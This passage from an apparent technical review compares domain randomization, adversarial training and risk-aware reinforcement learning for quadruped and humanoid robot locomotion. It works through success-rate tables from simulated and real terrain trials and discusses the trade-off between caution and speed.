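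The adaptive policy's 2 successes in 15 are also weak evidence about adaptive policies trained on a wider range of conditions, because it was trained only on flat ground. Lee and colleagues' student policy was trained on hills and stairs. But wider training can worsen performance in a particular condition. When Dai and colleagues tested a 15 kg load in simulation, their widely trained adaptive policy missed the commanded speed by 0.44 m/s on average, compared with 0.24 m/s for the policy retrained for that load, and its joints used about 50% more power.

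### An adversary and random noise with the same limits

The training ranges in *GRAM* do not include random pushes, so the robust policy may have gained simply from being pushed, whether or not an adversary chose the direction. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) controls for this better, although on a two-legged robot, the Unitree G1. Domain randomization and the adversary could both alter the robot's sensor readings, its laser-based map of the ground, its motor commands, and the strength of its joints, within the same limits.

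Training alternates between the adversary and the walking policy. The adversary is rewarded for tilting, shaking and toppling the robot, but receives a fixed penalty for every step on which it attacks, so it learns to wait for moments when the robot is vulnerable. It mostly left the robot alone on flat ground, but attacked as the robot was about to climb stairs.

Each policy crossed each of five real terrains 20 times. The table gives success rates.

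| Terrain | Domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Adversarial training raised the number of successes from 64 to 90 in 100 runs per policy. The gains were largest on slopes and stairs, which also appear in the simulated tests. There the randomized policy often tripped on thin ridges where pieces of terrain met, because the map did not show them. The adversary had added errors to the same map in training, which may explain much of the improvement.

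Gravel, sand and grass are better tests of transfer to new kinds of terrain, since the simulation had only flat ground, slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Across the three new terrains, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 55 of 60 runs and the randomized policy in 44. The difference is about two and a half standard errors, though the results from any one of these terrains would not be convincing alone.

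This evidence favors a worst-case method over domain randomization more strongly than the Go2 trials do. The comparison is still not perfectly equal, because adversarial training began from a policy that could already walk, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't state whether the randomized policy received the same total training.

They also found that using a selective adversary reduced the performance lost to robust training. In undisturbed simulation, the policy trained against it followed speed commands slightly better than the randomized one, with an error of 0.195 m/s compared with 0.206. When the adversary attacked at every step, raising its limits made the policy trained against it lose more performance in undisturbed conditions than the randomized policy did. Shi and colleagues' repaired controller, which faced its adversary only 5% of the time, had also kept its accuracy. But the robust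 policy in *GRAM* met pushes just as rarely and still lost performance, so infrequent attacks don't always prevent the loss.

### How much caution is best?

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, varied the amount of caution on a Go2 without using an adversary. Their method maximizes average return but adds a penalty whenever the average return of the worst runs falls below a moving target. The share of runs counted as worst can be 5%, 25% or any other value, and a smaller share produces a more cautious policy. Unlike EPOpt, which learns only from the worst runs, this method also learns from the rest.

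Zeng and Dixit trained all policies on flat ground with the same small variations in joint control and sensor noise. The comparison policy used ordinary PPO, so it was effectively trained with domain randomization over those ranges. They then tested 10 training runs of each policy in eight simulations that differed from training. The most cautious policy did best on rough ground, under random pushes, with delayed commands and with a drifting speed estimate. Its average return was nearly twice that of PPO with delayed commands and with a drifting speed estimate.

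PPO did best when the joint gain varied more widely than in training and when the ground sloped by 20 degrees. Between the gain and the delay, the cautious policy had the advantage under the delay, which was less like its training because it was a new kind of change rather than a wider range of a familiar one. The slope doesn't fit this pattern, since it was also a new kind of change and PPO did best on it.

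On the real robot, Zeng and Dixit ran 15 trials per policy in each of three settings. The turf covered soft cones 11 cm high, and a run counted as a success if the robot stayed on its feet for 80 seconds.

| Setting | Measure | Worst 5% | Worst 25% | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat floor | time | 18.0 s | 15.0 s | 12.0 s |
| Ramp | success rate | 55% | 70% | 30% |
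| Turf | success rate | 85% | 60% | 55% |

The percentages must be rounded, because 15 trials can't give exactly 70% or 30%. They support the trade-off found in simulation in *GRAM*. The most cautious policy took 50% longer than PPO on the flat floor and stayed upright most often on the turf. With so few trials, the gap between 85% and 55% on turf could be due to chance.

On the ramp, the intermediate policy did best. The most cautious policy took such short steps that it failed to climb in about 30% of the runs, and PPO, which tended to lose its balance, had the lowest success rate. PPO had done best on a similar slope in simulation, so the simulated ranking did not hold on the real ramp. Unexpected contacts between the robot and the ramp's surface may explain the reversal.

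No single level of caution worked best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit used a program to choose among the three policies. It tried each in turn, recorded its reward, and increasingly used the one that looked best. It settled on PPO on the flat floor and on the intermediate policy on the ramp, each within about two minutes. This is much slower than GRAM, which can adjust from one step to the next, but it relies on how well each policy performs rather than on how unfamiliar the movements seem.

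On the turf, the program rejected the most cautious policy, although it fell least. The reward mostly measured how well the robot followed its commanded speed, and this policy earned 1.01 per second, compared with 1.09 for PPO. In one run at full speed, the robot caught a foot on a hidden cone, and the cautious policy kept it standing but did not move it forward.
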